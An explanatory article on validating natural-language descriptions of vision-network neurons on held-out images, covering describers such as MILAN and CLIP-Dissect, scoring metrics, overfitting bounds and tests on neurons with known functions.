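# Held-out validation of vision neuron descriptions

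## How a vision neuron gets its description and its score

Neuron description is a branch of interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks. Its methods give a neuron, one small component of a network that processes images, a short description such as "dog" or "horizontal stripes", which should tell a reader which images activate it. Held-out validation means checking the description on images that weren't used to produce it. Many published evaluations score a description on the same images it came from, which makes the scores too high.

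Accuracy matters because people search these descriptions to audit networks. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, searched for words such as "face" and "nose" in the descriptions of neurons from image classifiers trained on pictures with blurred faces. They found 142 neurons that still responded selectively to human faces. They inspected the hits by hand, which would probably have caught any wrong ones, but the search would have missed a face neuron with the wrong description.

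### Neurons, activations and exemplars

An image classifier passes a picture through a series of layers and returns a class such as "sea lion". Each layer has many components that compute new numbers from the previous layer's output. In a convolutional network, a common design for images, the component of interest is usually a channel, a small filter that slides across its input and produces one number at each position. These numbers form a map, with high values where the input matches the filter's pattern. Averaging the map gives a single number for the whole image, called the activation. A "neuron" (or "unit") is any component that yields one such number per image.

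Some researchers take the largest value in the map instead of the average. A small, intense patch gives a high maximum and a low average, so the choice can change which images rank highest.

To describe a neuron, researchers run a collection of images, called the probe dataset, through the network and rank the images by how strongly they activate the neuron. The top-ranked images, or sometimes only crops of them, are the exemplars. The method that turns exemplars into text is the describer.

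In principle, a neuron's exemplars are all the image patches in the world that activate it above some threshold. Since nobody can collect them all, Hernandez and colleagues use the 15 most activating images in the probe dataset, and they acknowledge that these do not completely characterise what the neuron does. Their opening example is a neuron in a scene classifier that fires on grass near animals but not on grass without animals nearby. Its top images contain both grass and animals. Only images of empty meadows, much further down the list, could show that grass alone is not enough.

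### Three describers, step by step

**MILAN**, the method of Hernandez and colleagues, generates free-form captions. It takes the neuron's 15 top images and marks the region of each where the neuron's activation exceeds its 99th percentile. A captioning network then takes all 15 regions together and generates 50 candidate captions. To train this network, the team paid crowd workers to describe about 20,000 neurons from seven networks. Three workers per neuron each summarised the highlighted regions of its exemplars in one sentence.

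The last step picks one caption from the 50. MILAN takes the caption d with the highest value of

log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

where p(d | E) is the probability that a person would write d for these exemplars E, and p(d) is the probability that a person would write d for any neuron at all. With λ = 1 the expression is the pointwise mutual information between caption and exemplars, a measure of how much likelier the caption becomes once one has seen the images. The subtraction works against vague captions. Suppose "coloured objects" has a probability of 0.10 given the exemplars and 0.05 in general, while "splashes of water" has 0.06 and 0.0001. The vague caption is the likelier of the two, yet at λ = 0.2 it scores −1.70 against −0.97, and the splashes win. At full weight the subtraction also punished ordinary words like "the" and produced broken English, which is why the team settled on 0.2.

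**CLIP-Dissect** needs no captions and no training. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, built it on CLIP, an OpenAI model that places pictures and texts in a common space so that a picture lies close to a text that fits it. The procedure has three steps:

1. Use CLIP to compute how well every probe image matches every entry in a word list, by default the 20,000 most common English words.
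2. Run the probe images through the network under study and record the neuron's activation on each.
3. Give the neuron the word whose pattern of matches is most similar to its pattern of activations.

The label depends on how the third step measures similarity. Plain cosine similarity did badly, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron. The measure that worked best, SoftWPMI, is related to MILAN's formula. It gives each image a weight w for belonging to the neuron's exemplars, which is 0.998 for the top image, falls linearly to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is zero for all others. If p is the probability CLIP assigns to a word for that image, the image adds log(1 + w(p − 1)) to the word's score. A word therefore loses about 6.2 points if it does not fit the top image at all, and about 3.5 if it does not fit the hundredth. Although the second step records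 activations on the whole probe dataset, only these 100 images affect how well a word fits the neuron. SoftWPMI then subtracts a term for how well the word fits the other neurons in the same layer, so that a word that suits every neuron gains little.

*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) presents **Describe-and-Dissect**, a method that chains together several off-the-shelf models. It first crops the most strongly activating regions of the top images and adds these crops to the probe dataset, to keep the captions from describing irrelevant parts of a scene. It also keeps the whole images, because crops alone can mislead. For one early-layer neuron, the crops showed only "blue", while the whole images revealed an aquatic theme.

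The method takes the images with the highest activation from the enlarged set. BLIP, an image-captioning model, describes each one separately, and the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo shortens these captions and merges them into five candidate labels. The prompt specifies a label of one to five words that covers "most, not necessarily all" of what the captions share, so a label can leave out some of the images by design.

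The method then selects among the five candidates. It uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to draw ten pictures for each candidate and runs all fifty through the network. A candidate does well if its five best pictures rank high among the fifty by activation. The method multiplies the candidate's score on this test by the average CLIP similarity between its pictures and the original exemplars.

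Four other describers come up often in this literature. Network Dissection (Bau et al., 2017) was the first automatic one. It compares the regions where a neuron fires with the pixel-level labels in the Broden dataset and assigns the label that overlaps best. INVERT (Bykov et al., 2023) also uses labelled data, but with whole images, and favours labels whose images activate the neuron more than other images do. FALCON (Kalibhat et al., 2023) resembles CLIP-Dissect but crops the neuron's top images and adds similar images that barely activate it. MAIA (Shaham et al., 2024) is an automated agent that runs experiments on a neuron, and its developers tested its descriptions on generated images.

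### Where images can be reused

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) state in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that the dataset used to evaluate a description should be disjoint from the one used to produce it, to avoid overfitting. There are several ways to break this rule, and some are much easier to spot than others.

The obvious way to score a description is to check it against the exemplars used to produce it. Oikarinen and Weng showed raters a neuron's ten most activating images and asked whether the description matched them. Those ten were among the hundred images used to choose the word. Bai and colleagues also showed raters ten top images, taken from the probe dataset their method had used.

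An evaluator can instead use lower-ranked images from the same probe dataset that are not exemplars. This is better, but those images may still have influenced the description. In CLIP-Dissect, an image outside one neuron's top hundred may be in another neuron's top hundred, in which case it slightly affected the choice of word through the subtracted term. The lower-ranked images also share the dataset's biases. If nearly every dog in the dataset stands on grass, they will do little to distinguish a dog neuron from a grass neuron.

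Reuse can also occur when the score that selects a label is then taken as evidence for it. Network Dissection computes the overlap between neuron and label across all of Broden, keeps the label with the highest overlap, and treats that overlap as the evidence that the neuron detects the concept. Oikarinen and Weng similarly suggest treating the winning SoftWPMI value as a sign of quality, with a cut-off at 0.16. They calibrated the cut-off against ratings of the ten top images, so even the calibration uses only the exemplars.

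Describe-and-Dissect chooses a neuron's final label partly by how strongly the label's generated pictures activate the neuron. The fifty generated pictures therefore don't count as held-out, even though they are new to the network when first tested. The chosen label may have scored well partly by luck, and reporting the same activations as validation would count that luck again. A new batch of pictures generated for the chosen label would count as held-out.

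### Two senses of "held-out"

Papers in this field use "held-out" for two quite different tests, and a describer can pass the first without anyone having run the second.

In the first sense of "held out," the neurons are new. Hernandez and colleagues trained MILAN on some of their annotated neurons and tested it on others, sometimes a random tenth of those from the same network. In harder tests, they went from one architecture to another, from networks trained on objects to networks trained on scenes, or from classifiers to image generators. In each case they compared MILAN's caption with the human captions for the same neuron, using BERTScore, an automatic measure of how close two texts are in meaning.

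This experiment fairly tests whether MILAN can caption an unfamiliar neuron as a crowd worker would, but it does not test the caption against the neuron. The workers and MILAN both write their captions from the same 15 top images, and no new images are used. Suppose they both write "grass" for the neuron that fires only on grass near animals. Their captions agree perfectly, but the description is wrong for grass with no animals nearby. Hernandez and colleagues present the experiment mainly as a sanity check of the learned models, and say it is not direct evidence that MILAN is reliable as an interpretability tool.

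In the second sense, the evaluator keeps the description fixed and compares what it predicts with the neuron's activations on images that were not used to write or select the description. This sense matters most for CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect because neither method learns from annotated neurons, so neither has a training set to exclude neurons from. "Held-out images" always refers to this test.

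### The scores

For a set of test images, the evaluator has two lists of equal length. The first gives the neuron's activation on each image. The second records whether the described concept is present, according to dataset labels, human raters, another model, or the prompt that generated the image. Oikarinen and colleagues show that nearly all published evaluations compare these two lists in some way, and they collect 18 different ways of doing so.

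Several of the scores need a yes or no in place of a number. For the neuron, evaluators usually count an image as "active" if it falls in some top fraction of activations, say the top 5%. The fraction is a free choice and it can move the result. The five scores that matter most are these:

- **Recall** is the share of active images that contain the concept.
- **Precision** is the share of concept images that are active.
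- **Intersection over union (IoU)** divides the number of images that are both active and contain the concept by the number that are either. Network Dissection computes it over pixels and accepts a label once the value passes 0.04, which leaves room for a lot of mismatch.
- **AUC** (area under the curve) is the probability that a random concept image activates the neuron more than a random control image, with ties counting half. Control images are ordinary images for comparison. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.
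- **Correlation** is the Pearson correlation between the two lists over the whole image set. It runs from −1 to 1 and uses the actual strength of each activation, with no cut-off.

Papers use the terms recall, precision and AUC differently. Recall and precision as defined here treat the neuron's activity as the truth and the description as a prediction of it. Researchers call this view simulation, because a person given only the description and the image would be trying to predict the activation. Other papers treat the neuron as a classifier for the concept, which makes the concept the truth and swaps recall and precision. Oikarinen and colleagues call the AUC defined above "inverse AUC" and use "AUC" for a score that treats the neuron's activity as the truth.

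### A neuron for pets

A small example from Oikarinen and colleagues shows how much the scores can differ. The probe dataset has six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron fires on pets, so it is active on only the first three. The example compares four descriptions of this neuron.

All three active images show an animal, so the description "animal" has a recall of 3/3. Its precision is only 3/6, because all six images show an animal and only three of them activate the neuron. "Dog" has perfect precision, since both dog images activate the neuron, but only two of the three active images contain a dog, so its recall is 2/3. "Pet" is the only description with perfect precision and recall.

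The recall, precision and IoU columns below come from Oikarinen and colleagues. The last two columns are AUC and correlation, calculated from their definitions on the same six images, with every activation set to 1 or 0.

| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU | AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
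| animal | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | undefined | undefined |

The last row has two gaps because every image contains an animal, so there are no control images to compare with and nothing for the activations to correlate with. An evaluator who looks only at a neuron's top images has much the same problem, because they see no inactive images that could count against a description.

The six-image example also makes AUC look better than it is, because "dog" seems to score lower there for being too narrow. A more realistic collection might have 1,000 images containing 20 animals, ten of them pets and five of those dogs. For the same neuron, "dog" now has an AUC above 0.99, because the pets it misses are only five of the 995 control images, and the other 990 do not activate the neuron. "Animal" gets 0.75, so AUC is still lower for a description that is too broad. Correlation is low for both, at about 0.71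 for "dog" and 0.70 for "animal".

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this idea into two general tests. They took concept labels that fit a neuron, randomly deleted half of them or randomly added enough to double their number, and checked whether each score dropped. Recall never dropped when they added labels. Precision and this version of AUC often didn't drop when they deleted labels, in large part because of rare concepts like the pets in the larger collection. Correlation and IoU passed both tests.

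## Why scores on the generating images come out too high

Even a well-chosen score comes out too high if the evaluator computes it on the images that produced the description. The describer picked that description over many others because it fitted those images. Part of the fit comes from what the neuron responds to, and the rest is luck, because any small set of images has some features in common by accident. New images that activate the neuron will have the features it responds to but not the accidental ones, so the description will score lower on them.

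Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (Russo and Zou, 2015) gives the example of an analyst who measures how strongly each of 2,000 genes correlates with weight change in 1,000 people and reports the gene with the highest correlation. In a new group of people, that gene's correlation tends to be lower. The drop is smaller if one gene correlates much more strongly than the others, since it would then rank first in almost any group.

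Gene measurements are noisy, but a trained network normally gives the same activation every time it processes the same image. For neuron descriptions, the chance variation comes from which images are in the probe dataset.

### A neuron with nothing to describe

In a hypothetical example, a neuron's activations have no connection to anything a person could name, so its 15 exemplars are effectively 15 random images. The describer has a list of 20,000 concepts, each present in 10% of all images and independent of the others. The numbers that follow are calculated from the binomial distribution, not measured on a real network.

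On average, a concept appears in 1.5 of the 15 exemplars. The chance that a given concept appears in seven or more is about 1 in 3,200, so about six of the 20,000 concepts will do so. The best match appears in 7.5 exemplars on average, a recall of 50%. On new images that activate the neuron just as strongly, its recall is 10%, the same as every other concept on the list.

If the winning concept is "umbrella", a reader sees umbrellas in half of the 15 images and reasonably but mistakenly concludes that the neuron responds to umbrellas. More exemplars make this mistake less likely. The best concept matches about 24% of 100 exemplars and about 14% of 1,000.

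Real word lists would inflate the score less than this one. Many words overlap in meaning, so 20,000 words give the describer fewer than 20,000 separate chances to match the exemplars by luck. Many words also name rarer concepts. If each concept were present in only 1% of images, the best would match about three of the 15 exemplars, which might make a reader suspicious of the description.

Other interpretability methods have produced explanations where there was probably nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which neuroscientists showed a dead salmon in a brain scanner pictures of people in social situations, and found "brain regions" that predicted social emotions. It argues that several popular methods similarly give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. One can run a similar check on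 a describer by shuffling a neuron's activations among the probe images, running the describer again and scoring the new description. This gives the score a description can reach by chance.

### How large the excess can be

There is a simple limit on the expected excess, meaning the average amount by which the score on the generating images exceeds the score on new ones. If the describer chooses among K descriptions using n images, the expected excess is at most

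√(ln K / 2n)

This limit rests on three assumptions:

- The score is an average over the n images of some value between 0 and 1. Recall is such a score, with a 1 for each image that contains the concept and a 0 for each that doesn't.
- The images are independent draws from the same population. For exemplars, the population is all images that activate the neuron at least that strongly.
- The list of K descriptions was fixed before anyone looked at the images.

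The limit follows from a more general result that Russo and Zou prove, which is that the expected excess is at most σ√(2I/n). σ measures how much the value for a single image can vary, and it is at most 1/2 for values between 0 and 1. I is the mutual information between the choice of description and the scores on the images, which measures how far the choice depends on luck. For a choice among K options, I is at most ln K. Substituting 1/2 for σ and ln K for I gives the formula above.

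The table shows the limit for several values of K and n. The two largest values of K are the sizes of Broden's concept list and CLIP-Dissect's default word list.

| Descriptions to choose from (K) | n = 15 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 50 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 1,198 | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| 20,000 | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.07 |

The limit depends much more on the number of images than on the number of descriptions. Going from 5 descriptions to 20,000 multiplies the limit by about two and a half, while going from 15 images to 1,000 divides it by eight. The imaginary neuron's excess stays within the limit, at 0.40 for 15 images, 0.14 for 100 and 0.04 for 1,000.

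For many real neurons, the excess is probably well below the limit. A score can't go above 1, so a description that truly fits 95% of the strongly activating images can gain at most 0.05 from luck. The largest overestimates therefore occur for neurons with weak or messy preferences.

The excess also shrinks if the same description would be chosen for almost any set of images. Suppose a neuron's label could be any of three words, each equally likely, depending on the probe dataset. Then ln 3 replaces ln 20,000 in the formula, and the limit for 15 images falls from 0.57 to 0.19.

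Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured how much labels vary with the choice of probe images. They made 100 new versions of a probe dataset by drawing images from it at random, with repeats allowed, and ran the describer on each version. For neurons in ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, CLIP-Dissect's most common label came up in 66.9% of the runs on average, and it took about three labels to cover 90% of the runs. Network Dissection's most common label came up in 79.2% of runs on ResNet-50, but in only 27.8% on the newer ConvNeXt.

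So the choice of label depends on which images happen to be in the dataset. But these figures don't directly measure how much too high the scores are, because if the label switches between two near-synonyms, both may fit new images equally well.

### When a large probe dataset is still a small sample

Yan and colleagues also derive a guarantee that covers every description on the list at once. For K descriptions scored on n images, with probability at least 1 − δ, no description's score is off by more than √(ln(2K/δ) / 2n). In the proof, each description gets an equal share, δ/K, of the allowed chance of error, and the shares add up to δ. For 20,000 descriptions, 1,000 images and a 5% chance of error, the margin is 0.08.

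The n in this formula is often much smaller than the dataset. For recall, only the active images count. For precision, only the images that contain the concept count, and for IoU, those that are active or contain the concept. (Yan and colleagues use "recall" and "precision" the other way round.)

This matters most for rare concepts. A concept present in one image in 1,000 appears about 50 times in a dataset of 50,000, so the margin for its precision is 0.37. AUC has the same problem because it also depends on having enough images of the concept. When Yan and colleagues simulated a concept this rare, estimates of AUC and precision were much less accurate than those of recall and IoU. So a describer that searches for the label with the best AUC can pick a rare concept by luck, even in a huge dataset.

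### Double dipping in neuroscience

Neuroscientists argued about the same mistake more than a decade earlier. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) call it "double dipping", which means using the same data both to select something and to analyse what was selected.

In one of their examples, people in a brain scanner looked at pictures of objects and judged whether each object was animate in one task and whether it was pleasant in the other. The team tested whether activity in the inferior temporal cortex revealed the task and the type of object. A scan divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, and the team first used all the data to pick voxels that responded differently in any two conditions. They then split the data, trained a classifier on the odd-numbered scanning runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. It identified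 both the task and the type of object with over 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

The team then replaced the brain data with random numbers and got equivalent results. Once they chose the voxels without using the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real data, the classifier could no longer identify the task, but it could still identify the type of object, with a lower accuracy of about 75%.

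This analysis split the data into training and test sets, but only after the test data had been used to help choose the voxels. The same problem arises if a describer sees the whole probe dataset before the evaluator splits it.

Of 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008, 57 contained this mistake in at least one analysis. Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not conclude that all 57 were wrong in their main claims, since the distortion could be small or affect only a side result. Likewise, scoring a neuron description on its exemplars doesn't make the description wrong, but the score is weak evidence that the description is right.

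### Does a captioner overfit if it never computes a score?

The argument applies to CLIP-Dissect, which compares thousands of words and keeps the best match. MILAN's captioning network doesn't search a list of words this way, so one might expect it to overfit very little.

In Russo and Zou's result, the excess depends on how much chance affects the choice of description, so a long list of options does no harm if the describer ignores most of them. A captioner that always wrote "objects" would have no excess, but its descriptions would be useless.

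A useful captioner has to depend on its exemplars. If seven of the 15 exemplars happen to contain umbrellas, a caption about umbrellas becomes more likely. Writing down what the images have in common is close to searching for the description with the highest recall on them, even if the network never calculates recall.

A second example from Kriegeskorte and colleagues shows that selection can bias a test even when it does not target the quantity being tested. They simulated a brain region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in condition D. They selected voxels by the difference between A and D, then used the same data to test for a difference between A and B. The test falsely reported a difference in 20 of 100 simulations, when a sound test would have done so in about five.

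MILAN also explicitly selects one of 50 candidate captions, and its preference for specific captions adds to the risk of an accidental fit. "Splashes of water" is much more likely to fit the generating images only by accident than "coloured objects", which fits nearly every image. The preference has a low weight, so its effect is probably modest.

The excess is hard to limit for free-form captions because they have no fixed list and the 50 candidates themselves come from the exemplars. *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing* (2016) points to a way round this in earlier work by Dwork and colleagues, which gives similar guarantees for any procedure with a short output, since there are only so many short outputs. For all possible five-word labels from a vocabulary of 20,000 words, ln K is about 50, and the limit on the excess is 0.16 for 1,000 images. For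 15 images the limit is above 1, so it rules nothing out. A real captioner uses only a tiny fraction of those labels, so the true excess must be smaller, but measuring how much smaller requires new images.

The objection holds best under three conditions:

- **Few candidates.** The captioner in practice chooses among a small number of stock descriptions. This is not enough by itself, since even 50 descriptions allow an excess of up to 0.36 with 15 images.
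- **Broad concepts.** A concept present in 90% of images can gain at most 0.10 from luck.
- **Many exemplars.** With 1,000 images, even 20,000 descriptions allow an excess of only 0.07.

MILAN uses 15 exemplars and leans towards specific captions, so there is little reason to exempt it from testing on new images.

### Four reasons a score can fall

When a description does worse on a stricter test, it is tempting to blame overfitting. There are three other possible causes, and a test can involve several at once:

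- **Reuse of images.** The description fitted its exemplars partly by luck, and the luck does not carry over to new images.
- **Restriction to the top activations.** A neuron might respond most strongly to Dalmatians and more weakly to anything with spots. "Dalmatian" fits the top 15 images perfectly and fails further down the ranking.
- **Failure to test whether the concept activates the neuron.** "Animal" has this fault as a description of the pet neuron, and no top image can reveal it.
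- **A change of image distribution.** A description can be accurate for one collection of images and poor for another, because the two contain different things.

The choice of image collection can have a large effect. Oikarinen and Weng used CLIP-Dissect to label the output neurons of a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The correct label for each neuron is the name of its class. CLIP-Dissect found it for 95% of neurons when the probe images came from ImageNet, 70.5% when they came from Broden and 46.2% when they came from CIFAR-100, a set of very small pictures. The neurons and the list of possible labels stayed the same. This experiment changed the images used to write the labels. A stricter test changes the images used to score them, and the choice of collection can determine the result there too.

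A random split isolates the effect of scoring a description on the same images that generated it. The evaluator randomly divides the probe dataset into two equal halves, generates the description from the top 15 images of one half, and computes its recall on the top 15 of the other. Both halves come from the same distribution, so a distribution shift cannot explain a fall in recall. Both sets contain only top images, so the test cannot show whether the description fails at lower activations or whether some images of the concept leave the neuron inactive. Any systematic fall in recall must therefore come from reusing the generating images.

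A wrong description can pass for the same reason. The description "grass" gets a perfect score in both halves for the neuron that fires on grass only when animals are nearby.

If the held-out part is much smaller than the rest, some of the fall in score may come from weaker activations, because 15 images are the top 0.03% of 50,000 but the top 0.3% of 5,000. Near-duplicates across the split are also a problem, because a description that fits one frame of a video by luck will fit the next frame too. Kriegeskorte and colleagues faced a similar problem with brain scans taken moments apart, and recommend keeping each scanning run whole when dividing the data. For images, the equivalent is to keep all frames of a video, or all photographs from one session, in the same part.

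Even a stricter score can be computed on the same images that were used to generate the descriptions. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) estimated correlation over a whole dataset with the help of human raters. This score covers weaker activations and penalises a description when images containing the concept don't activate the neuron. But the paper used the same ImageNet validation images to score the descriptions and, for most methods, to produce them. The effect is probably small for describers that use only a few top-activating images, because those are a tiny part of the 50,000. It may not be negligible, though, since the strongest activations have a large influence on a correlation.

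## Tests on neurons whose function is known

A description can get a low score because it is wrong or because the scoring method is bad. For most neurons it is hard to tell which, because nobody knows the right description. Researchers therefore also run tests on neurons whose function they know in advance.

These tests usually use the output layer of a classifier, which has one neuron per class. Training pushes each neuron to respond to images of its class, so researchers treat the class name as the correct description.

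### Describers on output neurons

Oikarinen and Weng used the 1,000 output neurons of ResNet-50 to decide how CLIP-Dissect should match words to neurons. They compared matching methods using ImageNet pictures, with the 1,000 class names as the candidate words. SoftWPMI chose the right name for 95% of the neurons, WPMI for 87%, and cosine similarity for 15.9%. WPMI is a simpler version of SoftWPMI that gives a fixed number of top images equal weight.

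The 95% is close to a best case, because the list contained the right answer for every neuron. When CLIP-Dissect chose from 20,000 common English words instead, the average similarity in meaning between its chosen word and the class name was 0.53, compared with 0.97 when it chose from the class names. MILAN and Network Dissection, which also had no list of class names to choose from, scored 0.28 and 0.30.

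The 95% may also be slightly too high, since Oikarinen and Weng made SoftWPMI the default after it did best in this comparison. They also tested a network trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, using only the 267 of its 365 output neurons whose class names appear in Broden. With Broden's images and concepts, CLIP-Dissect named 58% of these neurons correctly and Network Dissection named 44%. Much of the drop from 95% probably comes from Broden's images, since they had already lowered the accuracy on ResNet-50 to 70.5%.

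Scores on the images that generated a description can also be too low. CIFAR-100 contains no dogs or birds, yet with CIFAR-100 as the probe dataset, CLIP-Dissect gave the right breed to 46 of 118 dog neurons and the right species to 22 of 59 bird neurons. It correctly labelled two heron neurons from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. No exemplar contained a heron, so the correct label has a recall of zero on the images that produced it, and only images from another collection could show that it is right.

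*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) compared INVERT with Network Dissection on the outputs of five networks. Two were segmentation networks, which mark the region each object occupies. The table gives the share of output neurons each method labelled correctly.

| Network | Training data | Network Dissection | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN (segmentation) | MS COCO | 95.1% | 98.8% |
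| FCN (segmentation) | MS COCO | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 19.2% | 73.2% |
| GoogleNet | ImageNet | 19.7% | 82.2% |
| DenseNet-161 | ImageNet | 19.1% | 86.9% |

The gap on the three classifiers probably exaggerates INVERT's advantage. Network Dissection compares regions, but a classifier's output neuron gives a single number for the whole image. The team also had to build the region labels from rectangular boxes drawn around the objects. On the segmentation networks, whose outputs do have regions, Network Dissection did almost as well as INVERT.

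These results are only limited evidence that AUC, the score INVERT maximizes when it chooses a label, is a good score. Real descriptions are often too broad or too narrow, but a test on ImageNet's 1,000 classes includes few wrong answers of that kind, because the classes don't overlap and are equally common.

### Two checks for a score

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the question round and tested 18 scores with their two label checks:

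- The **missing-labels test** deletes each correct label with probability one half, as if the description were too narrow.
- The **extra-labels test** adds labels at random until there are about twice as many, as if the description were too broad.

The team rescaled every metric to run from 0 to 1. A metric passes if its score falls by more than 0.001 for more than 90% of neurons in both tests. All falls above 0.001 count equally, whatever their size.

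The team ran the checks on eight sets of real units. Four came from image classifiers trained on ImageNet and Places365, half of them output neurons and half hidden neurons. Two were sets of detectors for 112 bird attributes, such as wing colour, and the last two were output neurons of language models. They also simulated ideal neurons that give 1 when a concept is present and 0 when it is absent.

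Several of the metrics need a definition:

- **F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It equals 2·IoU/(1 + IoU), so it always ranks descriptions in the same order as IoU.
- **Cosine similarity** is correlation without first subtracting each list's average.
- **AUPRC**, the area under the precision–recall curve, combines precision and recall over every possible cut-off for how clearly an image must show the concept.
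- **Mean activation difference** is the average activation on concept images minus the average on all others.
- **Reversed AUC** is the probability that a random active image shows the concept more clearly than a random inactive one.
- **Top-and-random correlation** is correlation computed on 25 strongly activating images and 25 random ones.

The table gives the share of real units whose score fell, averaged over the eight sets.

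| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | pass |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | pass |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | pass |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | pass |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | fail |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | fail |
| AUC | 52.8% | 100% | fail |
| Reversed AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | fail |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | fail |
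| Top-and-random correlation | 87.8% | 60.3% | fail |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | fail |
| Spearman (rank) correlation | 64.1% | 49.2% | fail |
| WPMI | 95.9% | 58.8% | borderline |

The other four metrics are variants of these. Three of them failed. The fourth passed on real units but failed on ideal neurons for concepts present in half the images.

Recall can't fall in the extra-labels test, because every active image that contained the concept still has its label. Precision, however, barely changes when labels are deleted at random, because the deletion removes them from active and inactive images in the same proportion. On real neurons, precision rose or fell slightly by chance.

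Some widely used scores failed, including AUC and mean activation difference, the two scores in *CoSy* (2024). CoSy is a method for testing descriptions on generated images, and its developers also tried it on output neurons. WPMI's result depended heavily on its settings. In the extra-labels test, the WPMI score fell for 99.7% of the ImageNet network's output neurons but for none of the Places365 network's.

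IoU and F1 had one weak result that the averages don't show. On the 365 output neurons of the Places365 network, both fell for only 56.8% of neurons in the missing-labels test, while correlation fell for 99.1%. The cut-off for counting an image as active may be the reason, since IoU behaves much like precision when only a handful of images count as active. Correlation needs no cut-off, and it fell for at least 97% of the units in each of the eight sets.

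Adding or deleting labels at random may not reflect how people write descriptions, so the team repeated the checks on ImageNet using categories from WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific. For the extra-labels test, they replaced each class with the next category up, and for the missing-labels test, they replaced each broad category with its largest subcategory. Some percentages changed considerably, but no metric switched between passing and failing.

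### Why rare concepts cause most of the failures

Most of the metrics that fail work well for common concepts. When a concept is rare, though, AUC barely falls if the description is too narrow, as with the "dog" label for the pet neuron.

Suppose the concept appears in a fraction γ of all images, and the neuron is active on exactly those images. The correct description has an AUC of 1. After the missing-labels test deletes half the labels, every image that still has a label activates the neuron. The images that lost their labels now count as control images, and they activate it too. They make up γ/(2 − γ) of the controls. When AUC compares a labelled image with one of them, the result is a tie, which counts half, so AUC falls by

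γ / (2(2 − γ))

The fall is 0.026 for a concept that appears in one image in ten, and 0.00025 for a concept that appears in one in 1,000, as each ImageNet class does.

In the same test, correlation falls from 1 to √((1 − γ)/(2 − γ)), where γ is the fraction of images that contain the concept. The result is 0.69 for a concept in one image in ten and 0.71 for one in 1,000, so correlation detects the missing half however rare the concept is. IoU does too, because it excludes images that neither activate the neuron nor contain the concept.

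The results for the bird detectors support this explanation. The attributes they detect each appear in at least 5% of the images, and AUC fell for every detector in both tests.

Bykov and colleagues had noticed the same tendency in INVERT. Without restrictions, the label with the highest AUC was usually a single narrow class. They added a setting that requires a label to cover a minimum share of the images. For one neuron in ResNet-18, INVERT first chose "recreational vehicle or trailer truck or garbage truck", with an AUC of 0.96. With a minimum of 1%, it chose a much broader combination of vehicles, and the AUC fell to 0.82. INVERT users therefore have to decide how broad the label should be.

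Top-and-random correlation fails for a simpler reason. Its sample is too small to contain the mistakes. If the extra-labels test doubles the labels of a concept found in one image in 100, 25 random images have only about a 22% chance of including a wrongly labelled one. In the simulations, the score fell in 22.6% of runs. For a concept found in one image in ten, the chance is about 93%, and the score fell in 92.8% of runs. Oikarinen and colleagues note that an evaluator can safely oversample the top images by correcting for the uneven sampling when computing the score.

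An evaluator can also combine two metrics that fail in opposite ways, as F1 does with precision and recall. Recall is popular because raters only have to look at images that activate the neuron. One suggestion is to keep recall, measure precision separately on generated images, and combine the two into F1.

### Which score finds the right description?

Passing both checks is a minimum requirement, so the team also ranked the metrics by how well they separate right descriptions from wrong ones. They took units with known concepts, scored every unit against every concept in a list, and ranked all the pairs together by score. They judged each metric by the AUPRC of this ranking, which is 1 if every correct pair ranks above every incorrect one and close to 0 for guessing. They set cut-offs and similar options on 5% of the units and used the other 95% for the results.

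The first column of the table below averages ten settings, eight with vision models and two with language models. The other two columns come from the ImageNet network alone. One uses its 1,000 class neurons and the class names, and the other adds 400 neurons for broader categories and their names.

| Metric | Average of ten settings | Class neurons only | With broader categories |
|---|---|---|---|
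| Correlation | 0.877 | 1.000 | 0.940 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.904 |
| AUPRC | 0.841 | 0.999 | 0.884 |
| F1 and IoU | 0.814 | 0.999 | 0.876 |
| Precision | 0.804 | 0.999 | 0.859 |
| AUC | 0.757 | 0.942 | 0.812 |
| Mean activation difference | 0.695 | 0.999 | 0.187 |
| Recall | 0.672 | 0.999 | 0.083 |
| Top-and-random correlation | 0.661 | 0.999 | 0.437 |

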